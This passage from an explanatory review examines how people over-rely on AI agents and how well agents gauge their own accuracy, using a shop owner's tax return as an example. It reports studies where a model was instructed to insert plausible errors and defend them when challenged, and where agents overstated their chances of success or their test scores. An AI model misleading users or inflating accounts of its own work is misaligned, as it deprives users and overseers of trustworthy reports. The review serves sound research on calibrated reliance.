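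Explanations may still be worth including if the model is right often enough. Adding an explanation to the sources raised participants' accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If people reacted to a better model in the same way, the explanation would raise their overall accuracy whenever the model was right more than 8.7/(6.5 + 8.7), or 57%, of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people would be right on 74% of questions with an explanation and sources, and 69% with sources only. The gain would come mainly from people accepting more of the model's answers, so they would also accept more of its errors.

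Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Part of this difference may be due to the kind of person who clicks. Participants who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question, and they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages. Several participants wrote that just seeing links made a response more credible, so irrelevant or invented sources might well increase over-reliance.

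People also noticed some contradictions. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. But there were only three questions with contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so anyone who spotted a contradiction had a very good reason to reject the answer.

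In everyday conversations, assistants often appeal to authority without giving users a source to check. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from 2023 to 2025, each consisting of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. Among answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The records may omit some sources that platforms showed separately from the text.

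Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these exchanges. The records do not show whether users clicked links or searched elsewhere, so this figure excludes any such checking.

### Why did explanations help more on the LSAT?

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a much larger benefit from explanations. They gave 80 university students ten LSAT logic questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, a 2025 model newer than those Steyvers and Kim tested but older than the leading agents of late 2026. They chose the questions so that the model was right on six and wrong on four. Each student saw one of four kinds of help.

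| Help shown | Accepted the model's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the students who saw the model's explanations did better than the 60% they would have scored by accepting every answer. They beat the students who saw only answers by 24 percentage points. About 16 of those points came from accepting right answers more often, and 8 from correcting wrong ones more often. They still corrected fewer than half of the model's errors. Each group's correction rate is based on only 80 chances, because each group had 20 students who each saw four errors.

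The results probably differ from those of the experiment by Kim and colleagues partly because LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the passage. Someone who doesn't know how many people live in Brazil has to look up the figure to check it.

Cohen and colleagues ran two other experiments with visual puzzles, where it is harder to relate a verbal explanation to the problem. In one, 27 students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation in words or as a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer. After the explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, but average confidence had risen from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. In the other, with 100 students, accuracy did not differ reliably between those who saw explanations and those who saw only answers.

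The type of question can't be the whole reason, though, since explanations added no benefit in Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that experiment, and these again helped much less than the model's explanations.

What the explanations covered may also matter. ChatGPT-5 was asked to explain every option briefly, which may have helped students compare the options and notice when the case for the model's choice was weak. To explain Theta's wrong answers, Kim and colleagues asked a model why those answers were correct, which is likely to produce a one-sided argument. In the LSAT experiment, the errors were the model's own. The two experiments also used different models and participants, so their results don't show how much each difference contributed.

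For the shop owner, an explanation is most useful when it mentions facts she can check. If the agent says it treated the van as used only for business, she can correct the mistake because she knows about the weekend errands. But if it explains why one tax rule takes priority over another, she may find the argument convincing without being able to judge it.

### Warnings, highlights and hidden answers

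Designers have tried to make people more careful by adding a warning or making advice harder to accept. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three such changes with 400 people. Participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Half the advice on the LSAT questions was deliberately wrong. One group saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information, another saw red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability, and a third got advice that argued for an answer without stating it. A control group received ordinary advice.

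The table uses the usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance and covers the LSAT questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Advice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 34% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer left unstated | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting clearly reduced over-reliance, and so did leaving the answer unstated. Under-reliance was higher in both groups, but the increases were not statistically significant. Leaving out the answer had a clearer downside in the bean-counting task. The share of participants who moved at all towards harmful advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who did not move towards helpful advice rose from 9% to 33%. Participants had to finish a calculation themselves to get the estimate, and many may have thought it wasn't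 worth the effort.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how good the advice is. Suppose the LSAT rates held for an agent whose advice was worth following in 80% of disagreements. With ordinary advice, people would then make the right choice in about 62% of disagreements, compared with 54% with highlighting and 59% with the answer left unstated. Both changes would reduce over-reliance but make people's decisions worse overall.

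The disclaimer did best on the LSAT questions and would raise that figure to 68%. But the same text appeared with good and bad advice, so it could help people tell the two apart only by making them think harder. The improvement did not appear reliably in the bean-counting task, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a disclaimer they see every day. After seeing the advice, participants were not significantly more or less accurate with any of the changes than with ordinary advice.

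Highlighting uncertainty can even increase reliance. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more often. Marking uncertain relations between things in the answer did not raise agreement, but people clicked on fewer links and searched the web less. They may have seen less need to check the answer because they thought the markings showed that the system had already checked it.

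Another common suggestion is to have people think of their own answer before they see the AI's. The experiment by Bo and colleagues doesn't test whether this works, because everyone, including the control group, answered before seeing the advice. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzle experiment with 27 students, when a student's first answer differed from the AI's, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time if they had been least confident in their own and 35.9% of the time if they had been most confident. Having a first answer can therefore help people resist bad advice, but they may also resist good advice if they are confident and wrong.

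### What people do when they over-rely

How people work with a model may show over-reliance before their finished work does. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people working with GPT-4. The participants ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip, with 15 minutes per task. The researchers had instructed the model to include plausible errors and to defend them if challenged. They measured over-reliance by how many of these errors remained in the summaries and travel plans, and by how much worse people ranked the equipment with the model than without it.

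They then used software to group similar sequences of actions and found five patterns related to over-reliance:

- When planning the trip, people who over-relied copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit them. Those who relied less did so one to three times and sometimes revised what they had pasted.
- People who relied less spent time reading the task before turning to the model. Some reported forming their own idea of the answer first.
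- When ranking equipment, people who over-relied went back to the model's answer for each item. Those who relied less read it once and then worked through the ranking themselves.
- When summarising the article, people who over-relied moved quickly to large blocks of text, while those who relied less edited individual words and sentences.
- Some people who over-relied paused, seemed to doubt the model's ranking and asked it follow-up questions, then accepted its answer anyway.

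These are correlations. A person may copy quickly because they are short of time or care little about the task, and telling people to copy less might not make them better at finding errors. Reading the task first might help people judge the model's answer, or it might be something careful people do.

Only nine people doubted the model and then accepted its answer, but their responses show a problem with asking a model to check itself. One participant said they had told the model why they disagreed and its reply had convinced them. The model had instructions to defend its errors, so its reply was not evidence that it was right. A shop owner who questions a deduction may get a more persuasive version of the same mistake. She would learn more from looking up the rule on the IRS website or asking an accountant who has not seen the agent's answer.

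Several of these signs would also disappear if she delegated the whole return. The agent fills in the form itself, so she has nothing to copy and paste. To detect over-reliance, a designer would have to look at other behaviour, such as which lines she opens, which supporting documents she reads and whether she changes anything before she files.

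## What do people learn about an agent, and about themselves, from experience?

The wording and length of an answer are weak guides to its accuracy, but users can also learn from how the agent's earlier answers turned out. The shop owner might check some of the agent's work and rely on it more or less depending on how much it got right. How much she learns depends on how often she finds out whether the agent was right and how she responds when she does. She also needs to know how likely she is to be right herself, since the agent is worth following only where it is more likely to be right than she is.

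### Learning from a track record

Statisticians often use a Beta distribution to describe what a person believes about a success rate. Two numbers define it, α and β, which work as counts of past successes and failures. The estimated chance of success on the next task is

α / (α + β).

Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. A user who has never tried the agent still needs starting counts. These represent an initial opinion as firm as one based on that many tasks.

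Suppose the owner starts with 8 successes and 2 failures, an estimate of 80%. She then checks ten of the agent's answers and finds that five are right. Her counts become 13 and 7, so her estimate should fall to 65%. The same results would lower it only to 77% if she had started with 80 and 20, but to 60% if she had started with 4 and 1.

The counts also show how uncertain the estimate is. If m is the estimate and n is the sum of the counts, the standard deviation is

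√(m(1 − m) / (n + 1)).

With counts of 13 and 7 this is about 10 percentage points, so the agent's real success rate could easily be 55% or 75%.

Good and bad results should not always change an owner's estimate of an agent by the same amount. Starting from 8 successes and 2 failures, one more success raises the estimated success rate from 80% to 81.8%, while one more failure lowers it to 72.7%. An owner who thinks well of the agent should therefore react about four times as strongly to a failure as to a success. This difference follows from the arithmetic, though it can look like prejudice against machines.

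Now suppose she adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but by only half as much as she should each time. After the same ten results, she stops at 72.5% instead of 65%. This could change whether she claims a deduction that would save her $300 if the rules allow it and cost her $700 if they don't. She should claim it only if the agent has more than a 70% chance of being right. At 65%, claiming it would lose her $50 on average, but at 72.5% she would claim it and expect to gain $25.

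### How quickly do people change their minds?

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared people with this standard. They gave 240 US adults ten questions on each of three tasks. The AI was simulated, with answers scripted to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. For each question, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right.

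A person who changes her mind slowly may be right to do so if she started with a firm opinion. Someone with starting counts of 24 and 6 also begins at 80%, and after five successes in ten she should lower her estimate only to 72.5%. To measure how firm people's opinions were, the researchers asked participants at the start of each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. In the Beta model, the gap between these two estimates is 1/(n + 1), where n is the sum of the starting counts. Someone who answers 82% and 73% has a gap of 9 points, so her starting counts add up to about 10.

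Participants moved in the right direction, but at 0.52 times the Bayesian rate implied by their own answers to the hypothetical questions. Other ways of handling inconsistent answers gave rates of 0.47 to 0.49. These estimates are rough. The strictest analysis used only 3,430 updates, because many participants' answers failed quality checks. People may also overestimate how much a single result would sway them, which would make their actual reactions look too weak.

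When people learn slowly, their initial opinion of an agent matters more, and initial opinions vary widely. Participants' first estimates of the AI's accuracy were 8.4 percentage points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

Opinions also seemed to carry over modestly between tasks. Participants who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher than others started the next about 3 points higher. Part of this difference arose because some people are more optimistic about AI than others, whatever they see. When the researchers looked only at differences within the same person, the figure fell to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task is better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers randomized the task order. Participants started a task with estimates about 5 points higher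 after the 90% task than after the 30% task.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict for a real agent. The same model writes the owner's emails and prepares her tax return, so if she doesn't know how good it is in general, the quality of its emails is some evidence of how well it will prepare the return. But she could infer too much from the emails. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

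People's beliefs about the AI and themselves also predicted whether they let it answer. The odds of doing so were about 21% higher for each 10-point increase in their estimate of the AI's accuracy, and about 14% lower for each 10-point increase in confidence in their own ability. Biswas and colleagues' results tables show that self-confidence clearly mattered even after accounting for beliefs about the AI, although their introduction says it did not.

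### From one question to another

Participants in that experiment saw ten results on the same kind of question, but users often have to judge an agent on one kind of question after seeing it answer another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes how people make this judgment as a "human generalization function", which takes a question, a model's answer and a second question, and gives a person's belief that the model will answer the second question correctly.

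To measure it, they showed people a question and asked how likely a language model was to get it right. Then they showed how a model had answered a different question and asked people to revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and used these more often.

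People were more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer than after a right one. For random pairs of questions, BERT's predicted probability of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Under the Beta model, this difference need not be a bias if people expect the language model to do well.

A success can raise people's expectations of an agent on tasks it then gets wrong. In one case, Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly calculated how much of an increase in income consumers would spend. People who saw this became more confident that it could do a basic sum, which it got wrong. In another, it correctly tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical problem.

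It is reasonable to assume that a person who can do economics can normally do a simple sum, because people tend to learn easy things before hard ones that depend on them. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people apply this assumption to AI, using maths problems on which ChatGPT's success had no relation to how hard humans found them. People still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its performance, and this error could persist even after they had seen many results. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that participants predicted other people's choices substantially better than those of generative AI.

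Because of such mistakes, a stronger model can be worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user might correctly see that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, but assume that the stronger one can do all three.

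Suppose there are ten questions of each kind and a right answer is worth $10. The user gives the weaker model ten questions and gains $100. She gives the stronger model all 30, and it gets 20 right and ten wrong. If a wrong answer costs $5, she gains $150, which is more than she gains with the weaker model. If it costs $50, she loses $300. Even then, the stronger model would be the better choice for a user who knew where it failed.

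Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models that are now old. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer, and scored these beliefs against the models' actual answers. The score gives wrong answers more weight the more harm they do. GPT-4 had the highest score (0.569) when a user needs only 50% confidence to use an answer, but the lowest (0.379) when a user needs 99%. At 99%, Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the highest score (0.392).

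This is weaker evidence than the calculus example. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how sure people are of answers that turn out to be wrong, and their estimated average confidence in those answers was a little over 60% for all eight models. Because the score also adjusts for how many questions each model gets wrong, it suggests that people were slightly worse at anticipating GPT-4's errors, but not that they would lose more by using it, since GPT-4 makes fewer errors.

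### Does it matter which tasks an agent fails?

If people expect AI to find the same things hard as they do, a failure on an easy task should put them off more than a failure on a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this with 577 US adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

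People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a gap small enough to be chance. In a questionnaire, though, failures on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than failures on hard ones.

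People also seem to have reacted weakly to the errors they saw. If the tool kept performing at the same rate, a chance to win 50 cents was worth 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by only about 6 cents, rather than 20. The comparison is imperfect because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so their bids also reflected doubts about their ability to do that.

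Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters whether a tool's pattern of failures matches what users expect, and whether users can see the pattern clearly. A calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic and useless for conversation, but nobody finds this confusing. In their experiment, the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so participants could easily spot which ones the tool got wrong, but most users get no such help. DAPLab found that Claude Opus 5.5 does badly on medical expenses. An owner could cope with that weakness if somebody told her about it, but it would be much harder to work out from a few returns.

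### How well do people judge their own work with AI?

Knowing how good an agent is does not help a user much if she is wrong about her own ability. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 LSAT logic questions and required them to consult GPT-4o at least once on each. Afterwards, participants estimated on average that they had got 16.5 right, but their average score was 13.0.

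The participants did better than people in an earlier study, who scored 9.5 on the same questions without AI, but slightly worse than GPT-4o alone, which scored 13.7. Most said they relied heavily on the model, often by pasting in the question and accepting the reply.

They were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, averaging 77 and 82 on a scale from 0 to 100. The average AUC was 0.62, about as low as Steyvers and colleagues found for people judging a model's answers.

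A follow-up experiment gives reason to doubt that AI makes people overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues offered 452 people a bonus for estimating their score accurately, and had some of them answer without AI.

| Participants | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with AI | 16.5 | 13.0 | 3.5 |
| Follow-up, with AI | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Follow-up, without AI | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

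AI raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores together, so they overestimated themselves by about the same amount with and without it. The bonus did not remove this overestimation. Results may differ on other tasks. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with varying amounts of help from AI, and confidence matched accuracy best among those who worked unaided.

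Participants in the first experiment also overrated the model. Before starting, they guessed it would get 16.5 of the 20 questions right by itself. After using it on all 20, they thought it had got 17.7 right. Experience seems to have made their estimates slightly worse, probably because they had no way to find out which answers were correct.

Knowing more about AI did not help people judge their own performance either. People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. Two other parts of AI literacy, appraising AI critically and using it in practice, had no clear relation to the size of the error. These results are weaker than the claim by Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", quoted in *AI use makes us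 overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people with higher AI literacy also began with somewhat higher estimates of the AI's accuracy. Reading a lot about language models therefore does not necessarily make an owner a better judge of her own work with them.

### Do people get better with practice?

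Working with a good agent might improve or weaken a user's ability to do the task herself. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month at the MIT Media Lab. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

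Participants' accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher after the discussion than before it. The researchers had removed the items the AI misjudged in testing, so participants had good reason to accept what it told them. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all the decline came from fake items, which participants increasingly mistook for real.

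MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline "compared to before the study started", which suggests that people lost a skill they had at the outset, but the decline was between tests they took right after using the AI. At the start of each session, before any help, their accuracy was only 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that could be due to chance. The sessions took about 40 minutes, so tiredness or boredom might explain part of the larger decline. The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so it can't show that AI caused the decline.

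A month of practice with an accurate AI did not make people measurably better on their own, but the researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants as having come to believe that the AI was teaching them. One of the 18 complained in week 0 that the AI did not cite its sources, but in week 4 credited it with teaching them to compare several credible sources.

The way the AI helped may affect how much people learned. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions were better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards, with a correlation of 0.29, although they did slightly worse during the conversation. Rani and colleagues examined many conversational strategies at once, so this result is tentative and needs further research. The shop owner could spend years approving returns and feel increasingly expert without getting any better at finding errors.

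### Why track records are often weak evidence

Biswas and colleagues told participants the correct answer after every question. A shop owner rarely gets that kind of feedback. If the agent makes a mistake on her tax return, she may hear about it a year or more later, or never. The feedback is also one-sided, because the IRS might write to her about a deduction she should not have claimed but probably won't write about one the agent overlooked.

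Experience can mislead her if she assumes that a line is correct unless she learns otherwise. Suppose the agent gets 80% of the 50 lines in her return right, and she finds out about only one in ten of its errors. She will learn of one error and may count the other 49 lines as successes. Her counts would then go from 8 and 2 to 57 and 3, raising her estimate of the agent's accuracy from 80% to 95%. Another year like this would raise it to 96%. She would be updating as the Beta model prescribes, but counting nine of the agent's ten errors each year as successes.

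Her estimate would be more accurate if she counted only the lines she has checked and chose those lines at random. If she checks ten and finds eight right, her counts become 16 and 4, and her estimate stays at the correct 80%. Checking only the lines that look suspicious is a good way to find errors, but it would make the agent seem worse than it is.

Even a carefully kept record loses value when the vendor replaces the model, which may happen several times between one tax return and the next. The new model can make different kinds of mistakes. For example, an owner who learned to check a 2025 model's arithmetic would now be checking what newer models do best.

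The Beta model can allow for this by shrinking the old counts. Suppose she decides that ten results from the old model should count as much as two from the new one. Her counts of 8 and 2 become 1.6 and 0.4, and if the new model then gets five of ten answers right, her estimate is 55% instead of 65%. (Some methods do this continuously, by giving each result less weight as it ages.) But she then starts each tax season knowing less. If she also updates at half the proper rate, the vendor may replace the model again before her estimate is close to its actual accuracy.

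Keeping separate records for different kinds of question involves a similar trade-off. If the agent is much better on tax rules than on events in the shop, one overall figure will understate its accuracy on the first and overstate it on the second. But each separate record contains fewer results, so chance affects it more. Combining checked results from many users of the same model would provide larger counts within days of its release. She could learn a lot from these about how the agent handles common tax rules, but much less about whether it has understood her van.

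## Can an agent know and report what it does not know?

Since track records are often weak evidence, the shop owner might ask the agent how sure it is. A useful confidence figure for each line of her return would let her pay an accountant to check only the doubtful ones. This works only if the agent has some internal signal of when it is likely to be wrong and its stated confidence follows that signal.

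### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A model's confidence is a rough signal of whether its answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews how well confidence separates right from wrong answers to factual questions when a model has no search engine or other tool. The measure is AUC (also written AUROC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most values fell between 0.70 and 0.85. One method averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, while GPT-4o-mini, an older model, reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

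Filtering answers with a signal of this quality discards many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has an AUC of 0.71. If the model declines every question on which its confidence is below a cutoff, cutting the error rate to 5% means discarding 52% of its correct answers, so the user would see 36 of the 75 it could have given to 100 questions. With an AUC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%. It falls below 5% only at an AUC of 0.95 or more, which is higher than any method they found achieves on questions of this kind.

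Yona and colleagues propose that the model answer even when it is unsure and express its uncertainty accurately, a policy they call faithful uncertainty. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. Suppose the tax agent is well calibrated and has 60% confidence in each of ten deductions. If it left them all out, the owner would miss about six good deductions. If it lists them with a hedge, she can decide whether they are worth an accountant's time. They acknowledge that the policy doesn't help with every error. A model that misreads a rule the same way every time would state its mistake confidently.

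Yona and colleagues also argue that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and much less by better recognising which facts they lack. The AUC figures they quote come largely from older models, so newer results are a useful check. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test.

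A later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 44 points out of 100 and Claude Fable 5.1 43. Since Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right, its score implies that it got about 24% wrong and left about 9% without a full answer. It gave a wrong answer to almost three-quarters of the questions it did not get right. Most of its advantage over the models of 2025 seems to come from knowing more, as Yona and colleagues would expect.

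Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate, a measure of how readily a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, of 4.2%. That is the lowest of any model that answers at least 45% of the questions correctly, according to Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*. This might mean that it is much better at recognising its own errors, or that it declines many questions it would have got right, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which. On the same Artificial Analysis leaderboard, a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, probably because it declines many questions.

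### Does the agent report what it could report?

Asking a model to give its confidence as a number often adds little to what readers can learn from the wording of its answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) describes a test in which models gave each factual answer a confidence from 0% to 100%. Models from several families gave high confidence to wrong answers. Their confidence was near zero when they said they did not know, but readers could already see that from the wording.

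Letting a model withdraw its answers is somewhat more informative. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash answered 1,000 short factual questions and got 91.1% of them right. When it was then allowed to abstain, it did so on 29.2% of the questions it had got wrong and 7.6% of those it had got right. Withdrawing those answers would lower its error rate only from 8.9% to about 7.0%, because most of the wrong answers would remain.

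Some models also answer when an internal signal favours abstaining. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) studied small open models on questions with and without an answer. An internal measure of whether the model leaned towards answering or abstaining separated the two kinds of question with an average AUC of 0.81, but in 27% of the unanswerable cases the model still leaned towards answering. This suggests that developers could reduce some errors by making models more willing to abstain, without improving their knowledge of their limits.

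An agent with a search engine can look up what it does not know, but it still has to judge when to search and whether to believe what it finds. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) reports that fabricated evidence led agents to answer unanswerable questions instead of declining. The twelve leading models in the study never declined an answerable question in 864 tests, so they were not overly cautious. A link to a page about the deduction therefore does not show the shop owner that the agent had good reason to be confident.

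### Predicting success on a whole task

A tax return is a long task in which an early mistake can spoil later work, so confidence in single facts is not enough. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can predict the outcome of such tasks. Agents built on three models tried to solve 100 software problems, whose solutions needed changes to about four files on average. Another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. Before the work, it could read the existing code but not run anything. During the work, it saw the record so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished solution, and in one version it was told to look for bugs first.

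The table shows average estimates, with the AUC in brackets.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average is far too high. Seeing the finished solution did not help the agents tell success from failure, and all three had a slightly lower AUC afterwards. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the differences could be due to chance, but one case shows how a solution can mislead. Before starting work on a web browser's dark mode, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of a setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing code that looked plausible, but the code failed.

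Estimates made during the work fell as it went on, with Claude's average dropping from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But they fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a user would have learned almost nothing about the result from seeing the agent's confidence drop.

Looking for bugs gave the best calibration for all three models, at about twice the cost of an ordinary review. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates by 11 to 12 points whether or not the solution worked. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failures than on successes (18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude), as they should if the check is useful, but these differences could be due to chance. Anyone with a record of past results could get better calibration by rescaling the ordinary estimates, which Kaddour and colleagues found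 removed nearly all of the calibration error.

Asking several agents is not a safe substitute, because they can agree and still be wrong. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how overconfidence affects an agent's earnings. They offered each model nine coding jobs in sequence, chosen so that it could do half of them. Each job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. A model that took every job would earn nothing on average, while one that took only the jobs it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per job offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to take only about half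 the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept taking nearly all of them and earned about nothing. Both models chose roughly rationally given their estimated chances of success, so the problem was in the estimates.

Even Sonnet improved mainly by taking fewer jobs, since it did not get better at telling which ones it could do. In a separate test by Barkan and colleagues on longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, the reverse of what Kaddour and colleagues saw. One possible reason is that Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy that read the record.

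### Are newer agents better judges of their own work?

Results on models from later in 2026 are mixed. In preliminary experiments reported in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt computer programs from scratch and then guessed their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average, and their guesses had little relation to their actual scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, sometimes giving itself more than 90% for work that scored below 50%.

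Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it predicted 86% for two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. But on one very hard program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both predicted about 70%, when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%. If a user had learned to subtract 20 points from one model's predictions, doing the same with the next model would introduce new errors and still miss its worst failures.

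The same study shows that an agent can look calibrated by luck. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not tell long tasks from short ones, and both predicted that most tasks would take them around an hour and a half. Claude's forecasts looked good because it took 85 minutes on average, while GPT-5.5's were about four times too long because it took 17.5 minutes.

Agents have similar trouble where success is less clear-cut than in software. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent reviewed a data analysis and predicted how often other reasonable analyses would reach a more positive conclusion. The correlation between its predictions and the results was 0.34 when the data contained a real pattern, but only 0.18 when they contained none, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

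In *FutureSim* (2026), agents forecast news events, and 27.4% of GPT-5.5's wrong final predictions had a probability of at least 50%. *FutureSim* treats this as a sign of overconfidence, but it is weak evidence by itself, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong on many predictions made at 50% or 60%. The agents also came to treat their own earlier notes as established facts, which is more worrying. A tax agent that guesses in January that the van is only for business, and saves the guess, might rely on it in April without expressing any doubt.

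### Calibrators that read the whole task

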